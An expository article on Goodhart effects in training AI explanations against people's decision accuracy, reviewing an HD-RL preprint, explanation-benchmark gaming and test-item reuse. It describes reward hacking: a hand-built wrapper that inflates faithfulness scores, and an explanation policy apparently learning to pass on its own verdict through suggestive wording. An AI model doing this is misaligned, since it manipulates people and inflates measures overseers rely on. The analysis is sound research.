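# Goodhart effects when AI explanations are rewarded for the decisions of a fixed group of people on a fixed test

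## How an explanation is scored by the decisions it produces

AI systems that advise people often explain their advice with reasons, similar cases, or a note on what to look at. Developers can train a language model to write these explanations, but they need a score that separates good explanations from bad ones. One option is to show the explanations to people who have something to decide, check their decisions against known answers, and reward the model when they get more of them right. However, a model can raise this score without helping other people or improving decisions on other cases. Economists encountered the same problem with monetary targets in the 1970s, and it is known as Goodhart's law.

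In one task from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), for example, paid online workers look at a photograph of a plate of food and decide whether fat makes up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. An AI recommends an answer and explains it, for instance by listing the ingredients it recognized. The worker then gives an answer, which is either right or wrong.

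A *recipient* is the person, or the model standing in for a person, who reads the explanation. The *recipient pool* is the group of recipients whose decisions supply the reward. An *item* is one plate with its known correct answer. The *explanation policy* is the trained model that produces an explanation for each item. The *decision distribution* is the mix of cases that items come from, including how often each answer is correct and how often the AI's advice is right. A *decision-accuracy reward* is any training reward that is higher when recipients decide correctly after reading the explanation.

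### The intended objective and the measured one

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the goal down formally before training a model to help people spot AI-written text. Call the case $x$ and its correct answer $y$. The policy $\pi$ reads $x$, though not $y$, and writes an explanation $e$. A recipient reads both and takes an action $a$, which earns 1 if it equals $y$ and 0 otherwise. The objective is

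$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_H(\cdot\mid x,e)}\big[\mathbf{1}[a=y]\big].$$

$D$ is the decision distribution, and $P_H$ describes how the whole population of intended recipients would act on a given case with a given explanation. So $J$ is the chance that a randomly drawn recipient decides a randomly drawn case correctly.

Nobody can compute $J$, because most of those people and cases lie in the future. A developer can compute an average over $m$ recipients and $n$ items:

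$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=y_j].$$

If ten recipients each judge 24 plates and get 156 of the 240 answers right, the score is 0.65.

Even this is too slow for reinforcement learning, a training method that scores each of a model's many outputs and shifts the model towards those that score higher. Shu and colleagues therefore train with a *simulated recipient*, a model fitted to recorded human decisions that predicts how people will decide. Its output gives $q$, the predicted probability that a person who sees this case with this explanation picks the correct answer. Averaging $q$ over the items gives a simulated version of $\hat J$.

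Shu and colleagues trained with the reward $\max\{1+\log q,\,-5\}$ rather than $q$ itself, and subtracted penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. For a single item, the logarithm doesn't change which explanation ranks higher, except at the floor of $-5$, which only matters when $q$ falls below about 0.0025. Across several items, it can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose one policy achieves $q=0.6$ on each of two items, while another achieves 0.95 and 0.30. The uneven policy has higher expected accuracy, 0.625 against 0.6, but a lower average reward, about 0.37 against 0.49. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that a reward can favor a less accurate policy even when nobody is gaming it. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithm punishes low values of $q$ more heavily than a linear reward would, and they leave the comparison to future work.

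The bigger gaps lie between $\hat J$ and $J$. The $n$ items are a sample, and an explanation policy can fit their peculiarities. The $m$ recipients are also a sample, with reading habits and prior knowledge that other people may not share, and a simulated recipient adds its own prediction errors. The mix of cases can also differ between the test and later use. If half the test plates are fatty but only a tenth of the plates people meet later are, an explanation style that nudges everyone towards "yes" will score higher on the test than it would on the later plates.

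A different problem is that neither formula includes the recipient's understanding. If a model identifies the right answer 90% of the time, and its explanation signals that answer to a recipient who follows it, the reward is 0.9. If the recipient would be right only half the time alone, their accuracy returns to 0.5 without the explanation, because they have learned nothing about fat. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the explanation is for. An accuracy of 0.9 may be enough for someone who will always have the AI available. But the explanation is of little help to people who must catch the AI's mistakes or will one day decide alone, and $J$ does not measure this shortcoming.

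### Why anyone would reward decisions

The main defence of this reward, despite its many gaps, is that the alternatives are worse. Developers usually train on human approval, or on whether the model itself reaches the right answer. Shu and colleagues object that people often favour explanations that merely sound plausible, and that reasoning which leads a model to the right answer need not be usable by people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, supplies the principle behind the reward. It treats an explanation as information, worth whatever improvement it makes possible on a specified decision. It separates the most that any agent could gain from the explanation, the part of that potential gain that people's existing judgement does not already capture, and the actual effect of showing the explanation to people,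 which is what a decision-accuracy reward targets.

The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues are the usual evidence against scoring explanations by approval. They compared two kinds of explanation for the food task. *Inductive* explanations showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and *deductive* ones listed the ingredients it had recognized. The simulated AI was built to be right on 75% of 24 plates. In one experiment, with 183 people in the final analysis, participants did a proxy task in which they saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the other, with 102 people, participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw explanations (both kinds, in separate halves of the session), 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

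On the proxy task, 62% of people preferred the AI with inductive explanations, but on the real decision, 63% preferred the one with deductive explanations, and people trusted it more as well. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones. When the recommendation was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with inductive explanations and 81% with deductive ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

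The result is narrower than its reputation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanation types, so the case against relying on people's preferences rests on the plates where the AI erred, and each person saw only about three of those per explanation type. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and report the same main findings. Their figures also illustrate the case-mix problem. Taken at face value, they imply that inductive explanations produce more accurate decisions when the AI is right less than about 83% of the time, and deductive ones when it is right more often. A reward computed on this test, where the AI is 75% accurate, would favour inductive explanations, while one computed with a 95% accurate AI would favour deductive ones, even if the people had not changed.

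Later studies differ on whether explanations that people find convincing also improve their decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness made people rely more on the AI's predictions, with no meaningful gain in average accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations reached 72.5% accuracy, against 48.5% for those who saw only its prediction, and participants also rated the explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust. Training on approval would therefore have favored explanations that improved accuracy. Ratings are sometimes a fair guide, but a developer has to measure decisions to find out whether they are, and might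 as well then use those decisions as the reward.

Automatic scores don't involve people, but they are easy to inflate. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, examined explanations that highlight the words behind a text classifier's verdict. One standard score, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the classifier's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. In their illustration, a classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review, and 40% confident without the highlighted words, for a score of 0.3. They then wrapped the classifier in a program that recognizes inputs with the highlighted words removed. The wrapper reports zero confidence for those inputs and leaves the classifier's output on ordinary text unchanged. This raises the score to 0.7, the maximum for this example, although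 the verdict and the highlights are the same.

The trick raised comprehensiveness scores on real benchmarks. One highlighting method rose from 0.18 to 0.89 on a set of movie reviews, and another rose from 0.03 to 0.73 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Average gains were 0.59 and 0.63, while the classifiers' task performance did not change. On the movie reviews, words highlighted at random scored 0.65 once wrapped, compared with 0.38 for the best unwrapped method.

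Hsia and colleagues also beat a test designed to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. In this test, a separate evaluator model predicts the correct label from the highlighted words alone. For each review, they highlighted the ten words most typical of the label the classifier had already chosen. The evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass. It does much the same job as a simulated recipient, so the weakness is not confined to highlighted words. However, the researchers built these exploits by hand, and no human recipient took part. They proved that the scores can be gamed, but not that training would find a way to do it. Buçinca and colleagues did no training either, since their explanations were fixed designs. Both papers give reasons to try a decision-accuracy reward, but neither shows how it behaves under training.

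### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a pattern in past data tends to collapse once policymakers use it "for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces Goodhart's law to his paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Many writers cite *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Strathern on audit in British universities, while Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits a 1996 essay by Hoskin.

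Neither wording includes a mechanism for the collapse. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a *Goodhart effect* as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimization, and distinguish four mechanisms.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise alone. If the measure equals the goal plus a random error, selecting the highest measure also selects for a large error. When forty explanation policies are compared, the top scorer probably owes part of its lead to lucky guesses by its recipients. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Adding detail to a two-sentence explanation may help recipients, but a reward learned from such explanations can lead a policy to produce page-long lists that nobody finishes. *Embedded Agency* (2019)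 likens the difference between the two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It calls the regressional kind the easiest to beat, since a statistician can estimate the noise and discount for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call that kind unavoidable. Both can be right, because discounting the winner's score corrects the estimate but doesn't make the measure exact.

*Causal* Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that the optimizer's intervention does not affect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. A simulated recipient could likewise learn that explanations which quote the case tend to precede correct decisions, and then reward a policy for quoting at random. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second agent with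 its own goals. An explanation policy trained on its recipients' decisions might learn that this pool answers "yes" whenever an explanation sounds alarmed, and write alarmed explanations wherever it expects "yes" to be correct. Manheim and Garrabrant call cases where the regulator's own incentive creates the problem the cobra effect, after a story about a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. A training reward is this kind of incentive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set the adversarial variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, which may not be true of models built since 2022.

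Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new data than on its training data, by the same measure, whereas over-optimization is a real improvement on a measure that doesn't quite match the goal. Suppose recipients of a policy's explanations score 78% on the training items and 66% on fresh ones. The drop on fresh items shows overfitting. Now suppose a simulated recipient predicts scores of 78% on the training items and 77% on fresh ones, but actual people score 60%. Testing on fresh items would not reveal this gap, because the developer measured the simulated recipient's predictions instead of people's decisions. Detecting it requires testing with held-out people, meaning people who were not involved in training or in any choice between candidate policies.

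In practice, optimizing a wrong measure is hard to distinguish from overfitting when the measure is itself a trained model. Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a set of human preference judgements in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a language model against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The reward model was a wrong measure partly because it had overfitted to its half of the data.

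## A training run that taught people to spot AI-written text

Shu and colleagues' preprint describes one of the few experiments that have trained explanations on human decisions. Their method, HD-RL, trains a language model to write explanations, using a simulated recipient to predict whether people will decide correctly after reading them. The task was to read a short social-media post and say whether a person or an AI wrote it.

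In a final experiment with real people, those given the trained model's explanations got about 64% of the posts right, compared with about 55% for the best alternative. It is less clear why they did better. The explanations may have helped people judge the posts, or the wording may have revealed the model's own answer.

### From Reddit posts to a simulated recipient

The human-written text consists of 2,260 Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words, all from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. GPT-5.4 summarized each post and then turned the summary into a casual post of about the same length. The rewriting prompt banned bullet points, emojis, heavy use of em dashes and words in groups of three, which removed some of the best-known signs of AI writing.

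This produced 4,520 texts, half of them AI-written. The researchers split them into three sets: 2,712 for collecting decisions, 1,130 for training the explanation policy and 678 for the final experiment. They put each human post in the same set as its AI rewrite, so the final experiment contained no rewrites of training posts.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 wrote the explanations for the first set of texts. Each explanation lists two to six hints that begin with "Look for" (em dashes, for example) and never states a verdict. For each text, the researchers kept the two explanations that differed most.

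Volunteers then judged the posts on a public research website. They could stop whenever they liked, and the site showed them the correct answer after each decision. Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions, or about four for each pairing of a text with an explanation. Their accuracy was 51.3%, barely better than guessing. They were right about 61.2% of the human-written posts but only 41.2% of the AI-written ones, so they answered "human" about 60% of the time for both kinds of post.

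The researchers built the simulated recipient using Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model a text and an explanation, asked it who wrote the text, and recorded 5,120 numbers from its internal state instead of using its answer. They trained five small neural networks to predict from these numbers whether a person would answer "AI". The simulated recipient's output is the average of the five predictions. Its accuracy was 71.0% on texts kept out of its training.

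Shu and colleagues compare this with 72.9%, the accuracy of predicting the majority answer for every text and explanation. This ceiling is less reliable than it looks because each majority is calculated from the same four or so decisions it is used to predict. If people had decided by coin toss, the majority of four decisions would still match 69% of them on average.

A simulated recipient that saw only the texts is a more useful comparison. It predicted people's decisions with 60.8% accuracy, but always predicting "human" would have been right about 60% of the time. Almost all of the advantage over that baseline when the simulated recipient also saw the explanation therefore came from the explanation. The hints seem to have strongly influenced people's decisions, even though they did not yet help people decide correctly.

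### The reward and the final experiment

The explanation policy also started as a copy of Qwen 3.6. It wrote eight explanations for each training text. Each explanation received the logarithmic reward described earlier, minus the penalties for length and drift. The logarithmic reward was based on $q$, the simulated recipient's predicted chance of a correct decision.

The length penalty was 0.001 per token (a word or part of a word). The penalty for an extra 100 tokens was therefore 0.1, so adding them increased the total reward only if they raised $q$ from, say, 0.60 to more than 0.66. The other penalty was 0.04 times the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. This penalty discourages odd text that scores well with an over-optimized simulated recipient but means little to people.

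For each text, the training algorithm compared the scores of eight explanations and shifted the policy towards those above the average. Only differences between explanations of the same text counted, so easy texts gave the policy no advantage.

The researchers trained three other versions of Qwen for comparison. The first went through the same steps as HD-RL, but with 21,263 decisions generated by Qwen instead of the volunteers' decisions. The second gave its own verdict after each explanation and was rewarded when the verdict was right. The third learned from an AI judge that picked the better of two explanations.

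For the final experiment, the researchers recruited 693 people from the same population as before. Each person saw explanations from only one of the four policies. Together they judged the 678 unseen texts in 7,455 trials. The accuracies below come from a statistical model that adjusts for the difficulty of the texts and the skill of the participants.

| What the explanations were trained on | People | All texts | Human-written | AI-written |
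|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions (HD-RL) | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Decisions generated by Qwen | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correctness of the model's own verdict | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 95% confidence interval is 60.4% to 66.8% for HD-RL and 50.9% to 59.2% for the runner-up, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain comes from the AI-written texts, where HD-RL led by 12.5 points. Its 4.8-point lead on the human-written texts could be due to chance.

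In the unadjusted data, people given HD-RL explanations answered "AI" for 63% of the AI-written texts and 32% of the human-written ones. With the explanations trained on Qwen's decisions, the figures were 49% and 39%. Whatever the reason, people told the two kinds of text apart much better with HD-RL, rather than simply answering "AI" more often.

The group sizes are a concern. If each person had an equal chance of joining each group, the groups would have had about 173 people each, and sizes ranging from 119 to 230 would almost never occur. Shu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to random assignment. Perhaps the website used unequal odds, which would be harmless. But if people in some groups left before completing a trial, those who remained may not be comparable across groups.

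The experiment measured real people's decisions on texts held out from training, instead of relying on the simulated recipient's predictions. This rules out some simple Goodhart effects, because a policy that had only memorized its training texts, or only exploited errors in the simulated recipient, would not have helped real people with new texts.

But much else stayed the same. The participants came from the same population, and the researchers do not report excluding anyone who had taken part in the earlier data collection. The posts still came from Reddit, GPT-5.4 wrote the AI versions from a single rewriting prompt, and the hints began with "Look for". Half of the texts were still AI-written, which may not be the case in later use. The result therefore shows only that the gain carries over to new posts of the same kind.

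The experiment also had no group that judged the posts without explanations, and no group that saw only the model's verdict. Without the first group, nobody can say how far 63.7% exceeds what these people would have scored alone. The earlier 51.3% can't serve as that baseline, because those volunteers also saw explanations, which may have misled them.

### Better judgment or a passed-on guess

Shu and colleagues chose the "Look for" format so that people would make up their own minds. They argue that long explanations are tiring and that people may attend to the explanation instead of the text. With a short hint, people have to go back to the text to check whether the feature is there. A stated verdict would pull them towards the AI's opinion. Language models also follow the format easily, and software can compare the results. If the format works as intended, the gain comes from people using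 their own judgment on the more useful features that the hints point out.

The researchers acknowledge, though, that a hint can imply a verdict without stating it. They give the example of an AI-written post whose narrator is "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. Hints to look for "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" or "informal emotive language" both point to those words, but the first suggests that a machine wrote the post and the second that a person did.

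HD-RL's explanations show the same pattern. In one published example, the hints for a human-written post by a recent MBA graduate include "self-corrections, hedging, and imperfect wording". In another, the hints for an AI-written post about leaving construction work for the technology industry include "conversational hedging". Hedging can't help readers tell the two posts apart if it appears in both.

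The surrounding words in the hints do distinguish the two posts. For the graduate's post, the hints also mention informal phrasing, loose punctuation and repetition. For the construction worker's post, they mention "structured self-disclosure", "balanced contrast" and "neatly organized requests", and they describe even an ordinary personal detail, such as the writer's age, as part of a structure.

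For the construction post, the other three policies instead gave hints that mention natural sentence flow, authentic emotion and informal idioms, all of which suggest a human author. This fits the results, in which these policies did worst on AI-written texts. However, the preprint includes explanations for only four posts, which the researchers chose.

Researchers who evaluate written explanations call a related problem *label leakage*. *RORA* (2024) describes how an explanation can leak the label by restating or paraphrasing the answer, which gives an evaluator a shortcut. Connotation is harder to detect because the answer never appears in the explanation.

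An explanation can leak the answer and still be useful. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), human raters compared two collections of explanations for 120 commonsense questions. They found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the explanations from one collection and 30.0% from the other. Both collections leaked answers, and most explanations in the better one leaked the answer while also providing useful knowledge. HD-RL's explanations could also improve people's judgment while passing on a guess.

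### Could the wording explain the whole gain?

HD-RL's wording may have passed on the model's guess. Shu and colleagues do not test this, but some of their figures make it plausible. In the first round of data collection, people were right about AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the explanation's vocabulary suggested an AI, and 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human.

That contrast is only observational. Explanations may sound more "AI" when the post itself does, and people might have judged those posts correctly without the explanations. The figures also conflict with a separate analysis, which found vocabulary suggesting an AI in 52.8% of the explanations for AI-written posts. If people were right 65.3% of the time on those and 37.3% on the rest, their accuracy on AI-written posts would have been about 52%, but it was 41.2%. The two analyses must therefore have classified the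 explanations differently.

Even so, the contrast shows how training could amplify suggestive wording. Suppose the policy writes eight explanations for an AI-written post. Seven sound "human" and have a predicted accuracy of 0.37, while one sounds "AI" and has a predicted accuracy of 0.65. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each explanation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Leaving the penalties aside, the "AI" explanation gets a score of about 2.6 and the others about $-0.4$, so the policy shifts strongly towards such wording on AI-written posts of that kind. On human-written posts it shifts in the other direction. The policy isn't given the correct answer, so it has to infer from the post which wording will earn a higher reward. In effect, it can learn to classify posts and express the result through its tone.

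Qwen can certainly do the classifying. It got 76.4% right when the researchers prompted it to stand in for a participant, and the version that they trained on its own verdicts reached 85.7%. A rough calculation shows what this knowledge could be worth to recipients. On AI-written posts, people went along with the wording 65.3% of the time when it suggested an AI and 62.7% of the time when it suggested a human, or about 64% on average. If a model is right 85.7% of the time and always words its explanation to match its guess, people who go along with the wording 64% of the time will be right with probability

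$$0.857\times 0.64 + 0.143\times 0.36 \approx 0.60.$$

This would take people from near-chance accuracy to 60% without any improvement in their judgment. They would reach 63.7% if the wording were slightly more suggestive and they went along with it 69% of the time. If the model were right only 76.4% of the time, they would have to go along with the wording 76% of the time to reach the same accuracy. The calculation assumes that people respond to wording on human-written posts as they do on AI-written ones, and it uses accuracy figures from other versions of Qwen. Suggestive wording could therefore explain the whole gain, but the calculation doesn't prove that it did.

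HD-RL beat the version that used Qwen-generated decisions by more than eight points, so the human data made a difference, but this doesn't settle whether the hints inform people or sway them with their wording. Qwen can often tell who wrote a post without much help from a hint, so its decisions contain little information about what people need. People may need the hints because they don't know which features matter. But people who can't tell human posts from AI ones may also be especially responsive to tone, and a reward based on their decisions would then favor suggestive wording.

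### Evidence from fake hotel reviews

Experiments on another detection task show how much it can matter whether a hint points to an answer, though the evidence is indirect because nobody trained these explanations on human decisions. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from ones written by people who had only imagined their stay. Without help, the workers got 51.1% right. Highlighting the ten words that mattered most to a classifier helped them slightly. The researchers deliberately did not show which answer each word supported, because this would have revealed the classifier's prediction. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding that the classifier was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%.

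A follow-up study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), gave people a short tutorial before the test. People who then worked without help got about 60% right, and highlights in a single color didn't significantly improve accuracy. But when green marked words associated with genuine reviews and red marked words associated with fake ones, accuracy rose to about 70%. Adding the classifier's verdict didn't significantly increase it further, perhaps because people could already infer the verdict from the balance of red and green.

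The hint "Look for conversational hedging" on its own is like a highlight in a single color, since it directs attention without favoring an answer. "Look for neatly organized requests" is closer to a red or green highlight. The hotel experiments suggest that the second kind of hint would help people more, partly because it reveals which way the model leans. But people also learn something true from a red word about how fake reviews differ from genuine ones. They may learn the same kind of thing from a hint that calls a request neatly organized, if the request really is neat and they check.

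An explanation can also raise accuracy when it contains no information. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the 2018 experiment and found that, when people could see the classifier's verdict, highlighting the words most important to the classifier raised their accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't help anyone judge a review, but Lai and Tan had found that they made people more willing to follow the verdict, which was usually right. Under a reward for decision accuracy, most of this gain would have counted as good explaining.

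### Whether people got better with practice

If the explanations taught participants something lasting, their accuracy should have risen during the experiment, but it rose very slowly. Shu and colleagues estimate that the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) increased by 0.009 per trial. At this rate, ten trials would raise someone's accuracy from 60% to about 62%.

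People can learn a similar task much faster than this. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 254 native Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and picked the human one. One group was told the right answer after every pair, and nobody received explanations. The group with feedback got 65.1% right, against 55.4% for the other group. Its log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.053 per trial, which would take someone from 60% to about 72% in ten trials.

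The feedback seems to have changed how people judged the texts, too. Both groups did better when they found the human text easier to read than the AI text, but the effect was weaker in the group that got feedback. Those people apparently relied less on the assumption that readable writing must be human. Nothing in the HD-RL results shows a comparable change.

However, the two experiments used different languages, AI writers and participants, and comparing two texts side by side is probably easier than judging one alone. The HD-RL figure is also a single estimate for all four groups, so it cannot show whether HD-RL's recipients learned faster than the others. A good hint could help someone judge one post without making them better at judging the next. The slow improvement is evidence against a lasting skill, but the hints may still have helped people judge each post at the time.

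Suggestive wording probably accounts for a good part of HD-RL's gain. People's decisions depended heavily on the explanations from the start, the model could usually identify the author, and the published hints favour the right answer even when they name the same feature. The size of that part is unknown, but Guo and colleagues offer a way to make the question precise. Let $R_Z$ be the best accuracy an ideal reader could achieve from the explanation alone, $R_X$ the best accuracy from the full case, and $R_\varnothing$ the best accuracy without either, which is 50% here because the classes are equal in size.

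The difference $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ measures how much information the explanation provides by itself, and $R_X-R_Z$ measures what a reader could still gain by examining the case. If an ideal reader could identify the author of 80% of the posts from HD-RL's hints alone, the first difference would be 30 points. A large first difference would show only that the signal is available, since real people may not use it.

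To see how much people's answers follow the wording of the hints, researchers could show some people the hints without the post, and others the post with hints that name the same features in words with the opposite connotation. They could also have one group practice with HD-RL's hints and another with feedback alone, then test both on new posts without explanations. Higher accuracy in the first group would have to come from better judgment.

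## Reusing the same test items, and rotating them

HD-RL's final comparison used 678 posts that were not used in training. A developer with fewer labeled cases may be tempted to use one small test to supply the reward, choose between versions of the policy and report the result. The reported accuracy will then be too high, even if the explanations are good. Part of the excess is *selection inflation*, which occurs because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Its size depends heavily on the number of test items, and hiring more recipients reduces it only up to a point.

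### Why more recipients cannot replace more items

Suppose a developer compares a policy's explanations with a bare verdict from the same AI, and calls the difference in recipients' accuracy the policy's gain. The gain will vary from item to item. On one plate of food, an explanation that mentions the cheese might raise the share of correct answers by 25 points. On another, where the fat is in the sauce, it might lower the share by 15. The gain will also vary from recipient to recipient, because some people read explanations more carefully than others. With $n$ items and $m$ recipients, the variance of the measured gain $\hat g$ is

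$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}.$$

Here $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance of the gain across items, $\sigma_R^2$ is its variance across recipients, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variance, including chance in a single decision. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives this formula, with slightly different constants, for psychology experiments in which every participant responds to every item under both conditions. People can't judge the same plate afresh a second time, so a developer would more likely show each recipient half of the items with explanations and half without, and swap the halves for other recipients. This enlarges the last term and leaves the first two unchanged.

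Only the first term matters once there are enough recipients. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points across items, 10 across recipients and 60 for the rest. With 40 items and 25 recipients, the three terms are 10, 4 and 3.6, and the standard error (the square root of their sum) is 4.2 points. Ten times as many recipients would reduce it to 3.3 points, and an unlimited number to 3.2. Giving the original 25 recipients 160 items each would reduce it to 2.7. That would take 4,000 decisions, compared with 10,000 for 250 recipients and 40 items.

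Psychologists have often overlooked the first term. They average each participant's responses over all the items and then test whether the difference holds across participants. A significant result from such a test applies to other people who judge the same items, but it may disappear with new items. The psycholinguist Herbert Clark warned about this in 1973 for experiments on words. Judd and colleagues add that a small set of items caps the chance of detecting a real effect, although researchers tend to assume that any study will be sensitive enough if it has enough participants. With the numbers above, a test on 40 items would detect a true gain of five points only about a third of the time, however many people took part.

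### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good policies on 40 items, with enough recipients that the noise they add is negligible. Each policy suits some items better than others, so its gain on any given item varies randomly around its average gain, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each policy's score then has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{40}\approx 3.2$ points. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring policy looks about 7.9 points better than it is. With 400 items, the standard error falls to 1 point and the inflation to about 2.5 points.

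The same calculation gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of policies and items:

| Equally good policies | 24 items | 40 items | 400 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

The experiments by Buçinca and colleagues used 24 plates. Anyone who used those plates to choose among 100 identical policies could expect the top scorer to look ten points better than it is. This effect is much less likely to explain HD-RL's result. If the 20-point figure applied to its 678 posts, the top scorer among four equally good policies would look less than one point better than it is, and HD-RL led by more than eight points.

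Real candidates are rarely independent. Two versions from the same training run will mostly help or fail on the same items, and the luck they share doesn't affect which one scores higher. If the random amounts correlate at $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For 100 policies and 40 items, it is 5.6 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.5 points at 0.9.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how such correlations affect significance tests. They consider a company that privately tests 27 variants of a language model and submits the best to a public ranking. In their scenarios, the 27 correlated variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. A single model's lead must be about 1.6 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, while the best of 5 to 19 independent models needs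 a lead of 2.3 to 2.8. On a 40-item test, the required lead rises from about 5 points to between 7 and 9.

The correlation has to be calculated for the score that picks the winner, which is easy to get wrong. Yang and Chen fine-tuned one model in five ways and compared the versions on two benchmarks that count equally towards the total. The versions looked very similar across the pooled questions (a correlation of 0.90), but their total scores had a correlation of only 0.46 when the questions were resampled. The smaller benchmark had under 9% of the questions but produced 91% of the variance in the total. An explanation test could have the same problem if it gave equal weight to the cases where the AI is right and the few where it is wrong. With 30 right cases, 10 wrong ones and the same variance per item, the 10 wrong cases would contribute three quarters of the item noise.

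Training can inflate a score much more than choosing between finished policies can. HD-RL's algorithm compared eight explanations of each text. If the effects of eight explanations of an item vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best explanation is typically about 28 points better than the average. A policy that memorized the best explanation for every training item would gain up to 28 points on those items and nothing on any other. The memorized explanations do help with their own items, so collecting more decisions on the training items would confirm the gain without showing that it is limited to them.

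### What reuse has cost in practice

Nobody has measured how much harm reusing test items does when explanations are trained on human decisions. The evidence comes from image recognition, machine-learning competitions and chatbot rankings. In the first two, the results were better than one might expect from the arithmetic.

Researchers had tuned their models on the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled pictures, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, using pictures from the same sources and following the original labeling instructions. Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

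The drop has three possible causes: the models had adapted to the old test pictures, the new pictures were harder, or the new sample was unlucky. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, bad luck could account for only about one percentage point. The models with the highest original scores tended to lose less. For example, the best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a more basic one fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. The ranking hardly changed. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came out of the most rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder. They could almost reproduce the old ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest of their candidate pictures.

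*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors submit predictions for the whole set but see only their public score until the end, when the private scores decide the winner. The random split usually makes the two parts equally hard, so a public score well above the private one suggests that the competitor fitted the public part. The study found little sign of such fitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

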